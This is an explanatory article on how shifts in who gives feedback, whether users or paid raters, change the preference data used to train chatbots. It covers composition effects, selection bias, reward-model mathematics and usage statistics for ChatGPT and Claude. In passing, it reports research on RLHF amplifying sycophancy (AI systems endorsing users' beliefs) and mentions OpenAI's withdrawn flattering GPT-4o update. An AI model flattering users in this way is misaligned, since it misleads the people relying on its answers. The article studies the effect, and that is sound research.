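# How changes in who gives feedback shift the preference data used to train AI models

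## What is preference data, and what can make it drift?

Preference data are records of which AI answers people liked. Companies that build chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude train their models partly on these records because nobody can define a good answer in rules a computer could follow. But people can usually tell which of two answers is better, even when they couldn't have written either. The method for training models on these judgments is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Its results depend on who judges the answers. That group changes as a product grows, so the data can change even if nobody changes their mind.

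### From a judgment to a trained model

The standard record in preference data is a comparison between two answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on various models. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", a former president. The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change, so it is worth checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer. The record includes the question, both answers and the person's choice, but not the reason for it. They may have cared about the right name or liked the careful tone.

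A reaction is simpler. Suppose a user asks how to get candle wax out of a tablecloth, reads the answer and presses thumbs-up. The record holds the conversation, the answer and the thumbs-up. The user has made an absolute judgment by measuring one answer against a standard they have in mind, whereas the PRISM participant made a comparative judgment by choosing the better of two answers shown together. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which shares its title with the survey, that the winner of a comparison need not be correct, because it only has to beat the alternative.

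These records can be used to train a reward model, which predicts how much people will like a new answer. For OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The researchers removed the final layer of a language model, which produces text, and made the model output a single number instead. They then adjusted the model until it tended to give the preferred answer in each pair the higher number. Reward models can also be trained on users' reactions. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained one at Meta to estimate the chance that a user will mark an answer with a heart.

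The AI then writes answers to a large set of prompts, and the reward model scores them in place of people. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A penalty keeps the AI close to its starting point, because the reward model makes mistakes that the AI could otherwise learn to exploit. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the AI directly on the same records of people's comparisons, so anything that shifts those records affects these methods too.

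It is harder to say how much a change among the human raters affects the finished AI, because preference data are only one part of its training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's written specification of model behaviour, as well as whether users like it. Companies also use AI models as judges, and according to Lambert the balance between human and AI judgments in the latest models is unknown. The effect of a change in raters therefore depends on how much weight their judgments carry in training, which outsiders can rarely see.

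### Who gives feedback over a product's life

Before a launch, a company's staff and paid contractors judge the model's outputs. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's researchers wrote the contractors' instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, had passed a screening test. The prompts also came from a narrow group, because most customers at the time had come off a waiting list whose first members were OpenAI employees. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this tilted the group toward OpenAI's own networks.

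The first users after a product's launch are enthusiasts, who seek out new tools and forgive their faults. If the product succeeds, the general public follows. The uses change along with the users. In May 2025, OpenAI wrote that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had not seen as much even a year before. Products now collect judgments directly from these users, through thumbs buttons or by asking them to choose between two answers. Some companies use the results only to compare models, while others train on them. OpenAI trained on thumbs data for an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it withdrew within days.

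Lambert reports that professional workforces still produce the datasets for the most popular models, so a mature product draws on both paid raters and users. Either group can change without the other. For example, the user base may double while the contractors stay the same, or a company may replace its contractors without any change in its users.

Later, some of the most experienced users leave the consumer product for business plans and coding tools, and most of their conversations are no longer used for training. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on individuals' conversations unless they opt out, but does not train on business customers' conversations by default. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes the same default for commercial products. Feedback is an exception. Anthropic may train on a commercial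 customer's chat if the customer reports it by pressing a thumbs button, and OpenAI may train on an entire conversation that an individual has rated, even if that person opted out of training. Pressing the button can therefore determine whether a conversation enters the training data.

OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* gives evidence of the move to coding tools. It reports that by June 2026 the coding agent Codex produced 64% of the combined output of Codex and ChatGPT for enterprise customers. That figure measures text, and coding agents write a lot of it, so the share of people who have moved may be much smaller. OpenAI can also still train on Codex data from individual accounts by default. We can reasonably infer that consumer chat loses feedback from some professionals this way, but the number is unknown.

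The sequence from staff to enthusiasts to public is pieced together from such fragments. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process. He notes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both its full human preference data and an account of how its makers collected them.

### Four causes of drift

*Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review of research on drift, defines it as a change over time in the joint distribution of inputs and labels. The mix of inputs can change, the same inputs can start to receive different labels, or both can happen. In preference data, the inputs are questions and answers, and the labels are people's judgments. Preference data therefore drifts when the material people judge changes, or when their judgments of the same material change. At least four things can cause this.

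One cause of drift is a population shift, which is a change over time in which kinds of people use a product or rate its answers. This can change the preference data because people disagree about which answers are better. Even InstructGPT's contractors, who were screened and instructed, agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

The same raters can also change their standards. Someone who was impressed by a fluent paragraph in their first week may want sources by the end of the year. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) followed the same participants through repeated sessions and found preferences that changed over time. Rating itself may contribute to this change. An earlier edition of Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), lists as an open question how repeated labelling shifts a rater's preferences.

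The usual vocabulary doesn't distinguish these two causes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, lists "annotator drift", which it describes as labels changing over time, among the common errors in preference data, and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits. But a team's labels can change because its members grew stricter or because half of them left. Calibration makes sense for a rater who has slipped from the agreed standard, but much less sense for a newcomer who sincerely wants something else, because it would erase a real preference.

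Preference data can also drift because users' questions change. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) observe in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* that new topics appear and old ones fade in live use. If requests for code give way to requests for advice about a breakup, the share of thumbs-up can rise or fall even though every user would still judge each answer as before.

Finally, the company may change the model or the interface. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and users reacted to different answers after each one. Some of this change is deliberate. Developers try to collect comparisons between answers from the newest version of the model in training, because those are the most useful for training it. As a result, comparisons from spring and autumn seldom involve similar answers. Lambert says researchers have hardly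 studied how subtle interface changes affect people's behaviour. For example, he says people may think a model less intelligent if it answers too fast, now that they are familiar with models that "reason" before replying.

These causes rarely occur alone. For example, a company might open a free plan in the same month that it releases a new model, and the new users might ask different questions. If the share of thumbs-up ratings falls that month, any of the four causes could explain the drop. The effects of changes in users and changes in questions are especially hard to separate, because new users differ partly in what they ask.

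### Why a change of people is easy to miss

Preference data records new questions word for word, and new models or buttons have release dates, but there is often no record of who gave each judgment. In the Meta dataset that Han and colleagues describe, each training example contains up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the model's response and whether the user left a heart. It has no field for the user's identity or tenure (how long they had used the product).

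Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information "hidden context", which affects the judgment but never reaches the reward model. They imagine a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Its maker asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from richer families and prefer other content, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, even to the poorer students who need the information most.

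Their example covers a single moment, but it extends easily to change over time. Suppose the company had started in schools with mostly low-income students and reached the richer ones later. The feedback would have shifted from favouring the grant to opposing it. From the records alone, students would seem to have lost interest in financial aid.

This is why the textbook division of drift into changed inputs and changed labels can mislead. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) describes a business that uses socio-economic factors to make predictions about its customers. When its clientele changes, the change appears in the inputs, where an analyst can see it. If the columns that describe the customers are deleted, the same change appears as different labels on the same inputs, which looks just like a change of mind. The standard statistical model of comparisons does not reveal the difference.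 As Liu and colleagues explain, it assumes that every judgment follows the same probabilities no matter who gives it.

Companies may know more about the people who give feedback than their training records show. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* breaks down ChatGPT use by subscription plan and, for users who have stated it, by age, so the company can link messages to at least some facts about their senders. Privacy is a good reason to leave those facts out of training data, and OpenAI says it takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training datasets. A coarse label such as "first month of use" would reveal little about anyone, but it is not publicly known whether OpenAI stores one with each thumbs-up.

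### Who is missing, and who should count

Selection bias is the error that arises when people who give feedback differ from those who don't, and even a perfect record of who gave feedback would miss the second group. If retired users press the thumbs buttons far more often than students, the feedback will lean toward what retired users like. This kind of bias is fairly easy to correct by giving more weight to the students' feedback, as long as the analyst knows each group's size and the students who respond think like those who don't.

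The problem is harder when the chance that a judgment is recorded depends on the judgment itself. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random". Morandi and Viswanathan argue that thumbs feedback works this way, because users respond when an answer delighted them or, far more often, when something went wrong. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 800 satisfy the user and 200 disappoint. Users press thumbs-up on 1% of the satisfying answers and thumbs-down on 10% of the disappointing ones. The company receives 8 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down, an approval rate of 29%, even though 80% of the answers satisfied users. If the response rates stayed the same, collecting more feedback would only make the wrong figure more precise.

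Paid raters judge what they are assigned, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. OpenAI asked InstructGPT's contractors to skip prompts where the task was very unclear, and generally to skip those that required expertise they lacked. As a result, difficult and specialised requests were presumably under-represented.

Calling preference data biased assumes that it ought to match the preferences of some group. That group is the target population, the people whose preferences the training signal is meant to represent. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the public announcement of InstructGPT, says that the preferences of the people who shaped the data are not guaranteed to match those of any broader group. Ouyang and colleagues name several parties with a stake in the choice of target population, among them the company that trains the model, the customers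 who build products on it, those products' users, and people who never use the model but are affected by it. They add that no model can suit everyone's preferences at once.

Whether a population shift does harm depends on whom the company wants to serve. When the general public joins enthusiasts in giving feedback, the data becomes more representative of everyone who uses the chatbot, which helps if the company wants to serve all of them. The same shift does harm if the company is building a tool for professional programmers, because the data becomes less representative of them.

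## How can the reward change when nobody changes their mind?

The average preference in a company's feedback can change when the mix of people giving it changes, even if nobody changes their mind. Similarly, when a school takes in a large class of eleven-year-olds, the average height of its pupils falls even though no pupil has become shorter. This is a composition effect, a change in an average that comes from a change in each group's share of the total while each group's own average stays the same. Reward models learn from such averages, so a composition effect can change what they reward.

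### How groups combine into one signal

Suppose a chatbot's users fall into groups, and a stable percentage of each group prefers answer A to answer B. A group's influence on the data depends on how many messages it sends and on its response rate, the share of those messages on which it leaves feedback. The overall preference for A in the data is therefore a weighted average:

overall preference for A = Σ (message share × response rate × group's preference for A) ÷ Σ (message share × response rate)

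Σ means "add up over all groups", and the division makes the weights sum to one. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same average with a single weight for each group, the chance that the group supplies the feedback on a given pair of answers. Splitting that weight in two separates the two reasons it can change. A group may send a larger share of the messages, or its members may start to leave feedback more often.

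Neither change matters if the groups agree. If 70% of every group prefers A, so does 70% of any mixture of them. The changes also matter only if the reward model has no information about which group a judgment came from, because otherwise it could learn separate scores for each group. This condition is often met, since training records often don't identify the rater. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) write in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* that treating everyone's preferences as the same may be reasonable for factuality and safety, but not for matters such as style, where tastes differ.

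### Blunt or warm

Suppose someone pastes in a cover letter and asks whether it is any good. Answer A bluntly lists the faults, and answer B warmly praises the effort and then suggests changes. Specialists, who write for a living, choose A 70% of the time, and everyday users choose it 40% of the time. These numbers are invented, but disagreement of this kind is common. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Diverging Preferences* that raters' preferences diverged on over 30% of examples in two datasets, mostly because of individual taste or unclear requests rather than mistakes.

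Suppose specialists prefer A in 70% of comparisons and other users prefer it in 40%. At first, specialists send 80% of the messages. If everyone is equally likely to leave feedback, A wins 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 64% of comparisons. Then the product spreads until specialists send only 20% of the messages. Everyone's preferences are the same as before, but A now wins 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 40% = 46% of comparisons.

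Most reward models turn such percentages into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It gives each answer a score and assumes that only the difference between two scores matters:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. We can also work backwards from a win rate to the gap, which is the natural logarithm of A's wins divided by B's wins. The gap is ln(64/36) = +0.58 when specialists dominate and ln(46/54) = −0.16 when everyday users do. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible reward model learns these gaps, because its predictions match the share of votes on each pair it was trained on. The formula gives the same gap whether the split votes come from one person who can't decide or a crowd that is divided.

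A and B tie when specialists send exactly one third of the messages. Near that point, a small change in the user base can have a large effect because training exaggerates small differences in reward. In the formula that Li and colleagues use, the trained AI's odds of giving A rather than B equal its original odds multiplied by e^(reward gap ÷ penalty strength). The penalty keeps the AI close to its starting point. If the AI originally gave A and B equally often, a penalty strength of 1 would take it from giving A 64% of the time to 46%, matching the votes. With a strength of 0.1, it would go from 99.7% to 17%. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which the AI always gives the answer with more support, however slim the majority.

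A chatbot chooses among many possible answers, so training's effect on a trait such as warmth depends on whether that trait earns more reward on average. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this for the habit of endorsing users' beliefs. To a first approximation, training strengthens the habit if, among the answers the AI already tends to write, those that endorse the user's belief have a higher average reward than those that don't. If warmth works the same way, a shift toward feedback from everyday users could make the AI warmer across many questions.

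Actual reward models may exaggerate the difference even before this stage. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favoured one answer about as strongly when raters were divided as when they agreed, even when trained on every individual judgment. Keeping only the majority's choice among several raters, a common practice, makes the problem worse. If five randomly chosen users judged each pair in the example, A would win the majority vote 75% of the time at first and 43% later, so an 18-point fall in preference would become a 32-point fall in the training data.

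Chakraborty and colleagues tested the effect of group shares directly by having GPT-4 simulate users from two groups with different preferences. They trained a single reward model on the pooled judgments and varied the ratio between the groups. With equal groups, the model predicted the second group's choices correctly 70% of the time. This fell to 49% when the first group was twice as large and to 42%, worse than chance, when it was ten times as large, so most of the drop came by the time the ratio reached two to one. Accuracy for the first group rose from 67% to 72%. The prompts gave the simulated users clear-cut tastes, so the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't measure the size of the effect among real users.

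### When feedback hides the shift

So far, everyone in the example has been equally likely to respond. Now suppose the chatbot shows both answers and invites the user to pick one. Specialists pick one on 4% of their messages and everyday users on 1%. When specialists send 20% of the messages, each group supplies half of the feedback, because 20% × 4% and 80% × 1% both come to 0.8% of all messages. A wins 55% of the recorded comparisons, although it would win only 46% if everyone responded.

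| Specialists' share of messages | A's win rate if everyone responds | Reward gap | A's win rate in the feedback | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | +0.58 | 68% | +0.76 |
| 50% | 55% | +0.20 | 64% | +0.58 |
| 33% | 50% | 0 | 60% | +0.41 |
| 20% | 46% | −0.16 | 55% | +0.20 |
| 11% | 43% | −0.27 | 50% | 0 |

The feedback shifts as specialists become rarer, but A keeps winning until they send less than a ninth of the messages. While their share is between one third and one ninth, the company trains its AI to be blunt even though most of its users would prefer warmth. The feedback would not reveal this, because most users now belong to the group that rarely responds.

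Changes in response rates can also shift the data when the user base stays the same. If the company made the invitation more prominent and everyday users began to respond to 4% of their messages too, A's recorded win rate would drop from 55% to 46%. The data would have become more accurate, although the drop would look like a change in taste on a chart.

Groups can also respond at different rates because they use the product for different things. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) examines signals such as whether a user copies an answer. People often copy a good answer to a factual question, but they rarely copy anything from an open-ended conversation, even when they enjoy it. A company that counted copying as approval would record little approval from people who mainly chat.

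The table's figures would also be wrong if the data were missing not at random, for example if everyday users responded mainly when a blunt answer had hurt their feelings.

### Why new questions need not cause bias

A shift from questions about code to questions about breakups can also change the overall figures, but the reward model receives the question as part of its input. If everyone prefers blunt answers about code and warm ones about breakups, the model can keep scoring blunt answers high for code and low for breakups, however common each topic becomes.

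Statisticians call a change in the inputs alone "covariate shift". Developers usually fit reward models by maximum likelihood, choosing the model that makes the observed judgments most probable. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain conditions, this method needs no correction for the shift and no other method can beat it by more than a constant factor.

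The main condition is that the model must be able to describe people's judgments correctly. A model that is too simple has to compromise between code and breakups, and it will fit the more common topic better. Giving more weight to the questions that will matter later can help in that case. Ge and colleagues argue that today's large models are flexible enough to nearly meet the condition. Even then, a model that has seen few questions about breakups will make larger errors on them, although these errors won't consistently favour bluntness.

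The cover letter case differs because both groups ask the same question but disagree about the answers. When the mix of groups changes, so do the judgments attached to that question. However, real questions often contain clues about who is asking. Someone who asks the chatbot to "tighten the lede" is probably a journalist. If the wording reveals the asker's group, the reward model can learn to score answers differently for each group, which weakens the composition effect. But this only works when the asker also judges the answers. Paid raters usually judge answers to other people's questions, whose wording reveals little about the raters.

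### Separating new people from new preferences

In practice, the mix of users and their preferences may change at the same time. Demographers have long faced the same problem with death rates. A country with many old people can have a higher death rate than a younger country even if its people are healthier at every age. *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (2015), a history of such methods, describes how Kitagawa proposed in 1955 to divide the difference between two death rates into a part due to age structure and a part due to the rates at each age. Economists now use her method too, as in *Decomposing Wage Stagnation* (2026), which separates changes in who is working from changes in what each type of worker earns.

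*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) sets out the method's formula. Applied to preferences, it is:

composition effect = Σ (change in group's share × average of its old and new preference)

preference effect = Σ (change in group's preference × average of its old and new share)

Suppose specialists' share of messages falls from 80% to 20%, as before, but both groups also come to like bluntness a little less. Specialists now choose A 65% of the time instead of 70%, and everyday users choose it 35% of the time instead of 40%. If everyone responds, A's win rate drops by a total of 23 points, from 64% to 41%.

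Specialists' share fell by 60 points and their average preference for A was 67.5%, which contributes −40.5 points. Everyday users' share rose by 60 points and their average preference was 37.5%, which contributes +22.5 points. The composition effect is the sum, −18 points. Each group's preference also fell by 5 points. Since each group's average share was 50%, each contributes −2.5 points, for a preference effect of −5 points. The change in who gave feedback therefore accounts for almost four-fifths of the 23-point fall, but a company that looked only at the total might conclude that its users had turned sharply against bluntness.

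The same calculation works on recorded feedback if we use each group's share of the feedback instead of its share of the messages. With response rates of 4% and 1%, specialists' share of the feedback falls from 94% to 50%, and A's recorded win rate falls from 68% to 50%. Of these 18 points, 13 come from composition and 5 from changed preferences.

The split between composition and preferences partly depends on a convention. Kitagawa's formula uses averages of the old and new values, but an analyst could also use the old values and report the remainder as an "interaction". Both methods are arithmetically correct, and they give the same result in the example because both groups changed by the same amount. They would differ if specialists had kept their preference and everyday users had dropped from 40% to 30%. The total change would then be −26 points. Kitagawa's formula attributes 21 of these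 to composition and 5 to preferences. The other method attributes 18 to composition, 2 to preferences and 6 to the interaction, which arises because the group that turned against bluntness also grew.

A more serious difficulty is that the result depends on how the analyst draws the groups. Suppose half the everyday users were students who chose A 45% of the time, and the other half were retired people who chose it 35% of the time. If the students left, the everyday group's preference for A would fall from 40% to 35%, and the formula would count this as a change in preferences even though nobody changed their mind. An analyst who had recorded age would have classified the fall as a change in composition.

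Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply the same averaging to the changing states of individual raters. They hypothesize that prolonged stress changes what raters reward, but have not yet measured the effect. If they are right, the data could shift when a team spends more of its hours under stress, even if its members stay the same. In a decomposition by group, this shift would appear as a change in preferences.

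### What happens with more than two answers

With only two answers, the reward model gives the higher score to whichever one gets more votes. With three or more, it ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that this happens when the model's input leaves out context that affects the judgments, such as who is judging.

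In the simplest version of the fitting, the best-fitting scores make each answer's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. An answer with a higher score has more predicted wins, so ranking the answers by score gives the same order as ranking them by actual wins. The proof assumes unlimited data, a model that can give any answer any score, and comparisons spread evenly over all pairs.

An answer can therefore come first even if most people prefer a different one. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives the example of five people who rank three colours. Two prefer red to green and green to blue. The other three prefer blue to red and red to green. Red wins seven of the individual comparisons, blue six and green two, so red comes first although three of the five people like blue best. Red benefits because everyone prefers it to green.

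This also affects what happens when group shares change. The cover letter example can show this with a third answer, C, which is a rambling version of the blunt answer A. Both groups prefer A to C 90% of the time. Everyday users prefer the warm answer B to C 80% of the time, but specialists do so only 40% of the time. When specialists send 20% of the messages and everyone responds, A beats B 46% of the time and C 90%, for an average of 68%. B beats A 54% of the time and C 72%, for an average of 63%. The reward model therefore scores A above B, even though most judgments favour B when people compare the two directly. Adding C lowers the share of messages that specialists must send to keep A ahead from one third to 10%.

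How far the population must shift before the ranking reverses therefore depends on which other answers people have been comparing. If the company updated its AI to stop producing rambling answers like C, the ranking of A and B could reverse without any change in the users.

The theorem only approximates real training. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that actual datasets contain few of the possible comparisons, and that a reward model has to generalise from one question to another. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that seems to contradict the colour example: if only one person judges each pair, the ranking respects the majority on every pair. But the "majority" is then a single vote, so the result gives little assurance that the ranking reflects what most of the population prefers.

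### Votes do not measure how much people care

A comparison records which answer someone preferred but not by how much. In the Pell Grant example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, suppose the information about financial aid is worth +10 to a poorer student and −1 to a richer one. If poorer students fall from 60% to 20% of users, the majority vote, and with it the training signal, would turn against the information once they drop below half. The average benefit of the information would stay positive as long as they made up more than one eleventh of users.

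Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The two rankings agree in some cases, such as when hidden differences between people affect all answers in the same random way. The researchers also warn that it could be dangerous to simply favour the people with the most extreme preferences.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much this can lower average satisfaction. They say standard training serves a "mythical user" whose tastes best fit everyone's votes. They measure distortion, the worst-case ratio of the highest average satisfaction training could have achieved to the average it did achieve. For standard methods, this ratio grows at least in proportion to how consistently people choose the answer they like better. When a penalty also keeps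 the AI close to its starting point, the ratio can grow exponentially.

In the exponential case, people mostly compare answers that the AI rarely writes. The reward model becomes accurate about those answers but ranks the AI's usual answers in the wrong order. The construction requires a small minority of a particular size, so a change in who gives feedback could move a product into or out of this situation. But these are worst cases built for a proof, so we can't use them to estimate how much satisfaction real products lose.

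### Scores that show disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a partial remedy called distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one. One version predicts an average and a variance for each answer, and the other assigns probabilities to a fixed list of scores. Training adjusts the ranges until random draws from them reproduce people's choices. A wide range suggests that the answer's value depends on something missing from the model's input, such as who is judging.

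They tested the method on a dataset in which raters had judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. They calculated what fraction of the variation in scores the visible text could explain. In the version with averages and variances, this was 0.89 for the helpfulness data alone and 0.77 for the harmlessness data alone, but only 0.53 for the two combined. The drop revealed that the combined data mixed judgments made by different criteria.

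A company can also use the ranges to train more cautiously, by scoring each answer near the bottom of its range. The researchers tried this on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer to a safe one for 25% of these prompts. With cautious scoring, the version that uses a fixed list of scores did so for 13%. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66% instead of 68%.

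The method is less useful for detecting a population shift. In the cover letter example, an 80/20 split between specialists and everyday users produces the same variance as a 20/80 split. The range would show that people disagree about bluntness, but its width would be the same before and after the majority changed. Relying on choices between two answers also limits the method. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that working out how preferences vary across a mixed group of raters requires rankings of at least three answers.

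## How have users and raters changed?

Since mid-2024, ChatGPT's users have grown older, the share of its messages sent by people with typically feminine names has risen to just over half, and a much smaller share of messages is about work. Claude has also attracted more casual users, although the evidence covers a shorter period. Paid raters can change faster than either group, because a company can replace much of a team in a day. These figures describe people who use a product or judge answers for pay. They don't show who left feedback on AI answers, so how much these shifts affected preference data can only be inferred.

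### Two years of change at ChatGPT

The most detailed public record is OpenAI Signals, a collection of statistics about ChatGPT that OpenAI's economists publish. Version 3.0, from October 2026, draws on a sample of one million messages a month between July 2024 and September 2026. A language model sorts each message by topic and guesses whether it concerns work, so nobody has to read it. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, went through all 24 spreadsheets in the release and reported these changes:

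| Share of ChatGPT messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| From users with typically feminine first names | 42.2% | 51.8% |
| From users aged 18 to 24 | 39.3% | 30.6% |
| From users aged 65 and over | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| Related to work | 51.6% | 32.2% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Practical advice | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |

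OpenAI doesn't collect users' gender. According to the notes it published with the first version of Signals, it instead looks up first names in outside records and counts only names that belong to one gender more than 95% of the time. Someone called Taylor probably wouldn't be counted. Ages are self-reported.

These are shares of messages, so a user who sends 50 messages counts 50 times as much as a user who sends one. That is useful here because a group's share of user feedback depends partly on its share of messages. Signals has no data on response rates, which could also change a group's share of the feedback considerably. For example, if users aged 18 to 24 pressed the thumbs buttons twice as often as everyone else, their share of the feedback would have fallen from 56% to 47%.

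Counting people instead of messages gives a similar result for gender. Among users whose names OpenAI could classify, the share with typically feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, a summary of research from September 2025.

The user base has also spread well beyond English speakers. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), more than half of active users mainly used a language other than English by June 2026, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. Relative to July 2023, the number of users has grown fastest in Africa and Asia. High relative growth can add few users, since a country that goes from 10,000 users to 100,000 has grown tenfold but barely affects a product with a billion users. Still, the contrast with early preference data is large, as about 96% of the data behind InstructGPT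 was in English.

Older users' share of messages has grown much faster in some countries than in others. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) compared the second quarter of 2026 with the same quarter a year earlier and found that people over 35 sent a larger share of messages in nearly every country. Their share rose by more than 10 percentage points in France and Czechia, but only slightly in most of Southeast Asia. A worldwide average can therefore hide a much faster shift in who gives a company feedback in French or Czech.

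### Who is missing from the figures

Signals covers only ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, which individuals usually manage themselves. OpenAI leaves out business accounts and its coding agent Codex, so it warns that the data probably underrepresent business and technical use. Signals also excludes users who are under 18, have deleted their accounts or have opted out of training.

The missing accounts make the fall in technical requests hard to interpret. Programmers who switched to Codex or to an employer's business account would not be counted, even if they used OpenAI's products every day. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) says that Codex is probably shifting technical work toward coding agents. But the share of technical requests could also have fallen without anyone leaving. If the number of messages about programming, maths and data had stayed the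 same while ChatGPT's total traffic roughly tripled, their share would have dropped from 13.5% to 4.6%.

Either way, technical requests now make up a smaller part of consumer chat. Unless the people who send these requests have become more likely to leave feedback, they also have less influence on consumer chat feedback. They may have more influence on Codex data, which Signals doesn't cover.

Signals excludes people who opted out of training, which unintentionally makes it a closer match to the population whose conversations OpenAI may train on. The match isn't exact, because opted-out users who rate a conversation can still contribute to the preference data.

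Excluding deleted accounts could hide some of the change. Rijo (2026) explains in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* that version 3.0 uses a larger monthly sample than the previous release and restates the earlier months. If OpenAI drew a new sample for July 2024, it would have missed anyone who used ChatGPT that month but has since deleted their account. The early users in the data would then be only those who kept their accounts, and they may resemble today's users more than the full group did.

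The restatement also makes it unsafe to combine figures from different releases. In the 2025 research, the share of non-work messages rose from 53% in June 2024 to more than 70% a year later. In version 3.0, it rose from 48.4% in July 2024 to 67.8% in September 2026. Comparing the 2025 figure from the old series with the 2026 figure from the new one would suggest that work use had recovered slightly, although its share fell in both series.

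### How far could these shifts move an average?

In the cover letter example, group shares changed by 60 points and the groups' preferences differed by 30 points, so the composition effect was 18 points (60% of 30).

The measured shifts at ChatGPT are much smaller. The share of messages from users with typically feminine names rose by 9.6 points in a little over two years. If these users and those with typically masculine names differed by 10 points in how often they preferred some answer, and both groups left feedback at the same rate, the shift would move the overall preference by about one point. Even a 30-point gap would move it by only about 3 points.

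That is a reason to doubt that changes in gender or age alone have transformed ChatGPT's training signal, though a small change could still matter when two answers are nearly tied. Names and ages may also be poor guides to what people like in an answer. Expertise and experience with chatbots seem more likely to affect whether someone wants a blunt critique of their cover letter, and Signals doesn't measure either. Expertise could have changed much more than age.

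Work requests fell more, by 19.4 points, but this is a change in what people ask. It would cause a composition effect only to the extent that people who ask about work prefer different answers to the same question than other users do.

### New people or new habits?

The decline in work requests on ChatGPT seems to have come mostly from existing users using it more for other things, rather than from the arrival of the general public. In the year to mid-2025, more than two thirds of the growth in non-work use occurred within groups of people who had signed up at about the same time.

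Even so, the membership of those groups may have changed. If half the accountants who signed up in 2023 later moved to their employers' business accounts, work would make up a smaller share of the messages from the remaining 2023 users, although no individual had changed their habits. Growth in new countries is a weaker explanation. Rijo found the same trends in most of the roughly 150 countries in the data, so a change in the mix of countries can't account for all of those trends.

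How much people use a model also affects how much feedback each of them gives. OpenAI found that, among accounts created from October 2025 onward, users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they had at the start. They had also tried twice as many kinds of task. If they still rated the same share of responses, they would leave 50% more feedback a day. Long-standing users would then account for a larger share of feedback than of users, which would slow the effect of newcomers on the data.

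### Claude's newcomers and regulars

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use Claude. For the March edition, Anthropic (2026) compared conversations from one week in February 2026 with a sample from the previous November. On Claude.ai, the consumer product, personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations and coursework fell from 19% to 12%. Work use barely changed, from 46% to 45%, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

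School holidays explain part of this. The news site PPC Land reports that coursework fell by 12 points in countries where students were on a break and by 5 where they were in term. When students send fewer messages, every other use gains share. But if that had been the only change, personal use would have risen to about 38% and work to about 50%, so something else must have added to personal use and reduced work. Anthropic points to a wave of casual users who signed up from around February, and PPC Land says many people tried Claude for the first time after its Super Bowl adverts. Coding was also moving from Claude.ai to Claude Code, a separate tool for programmers.

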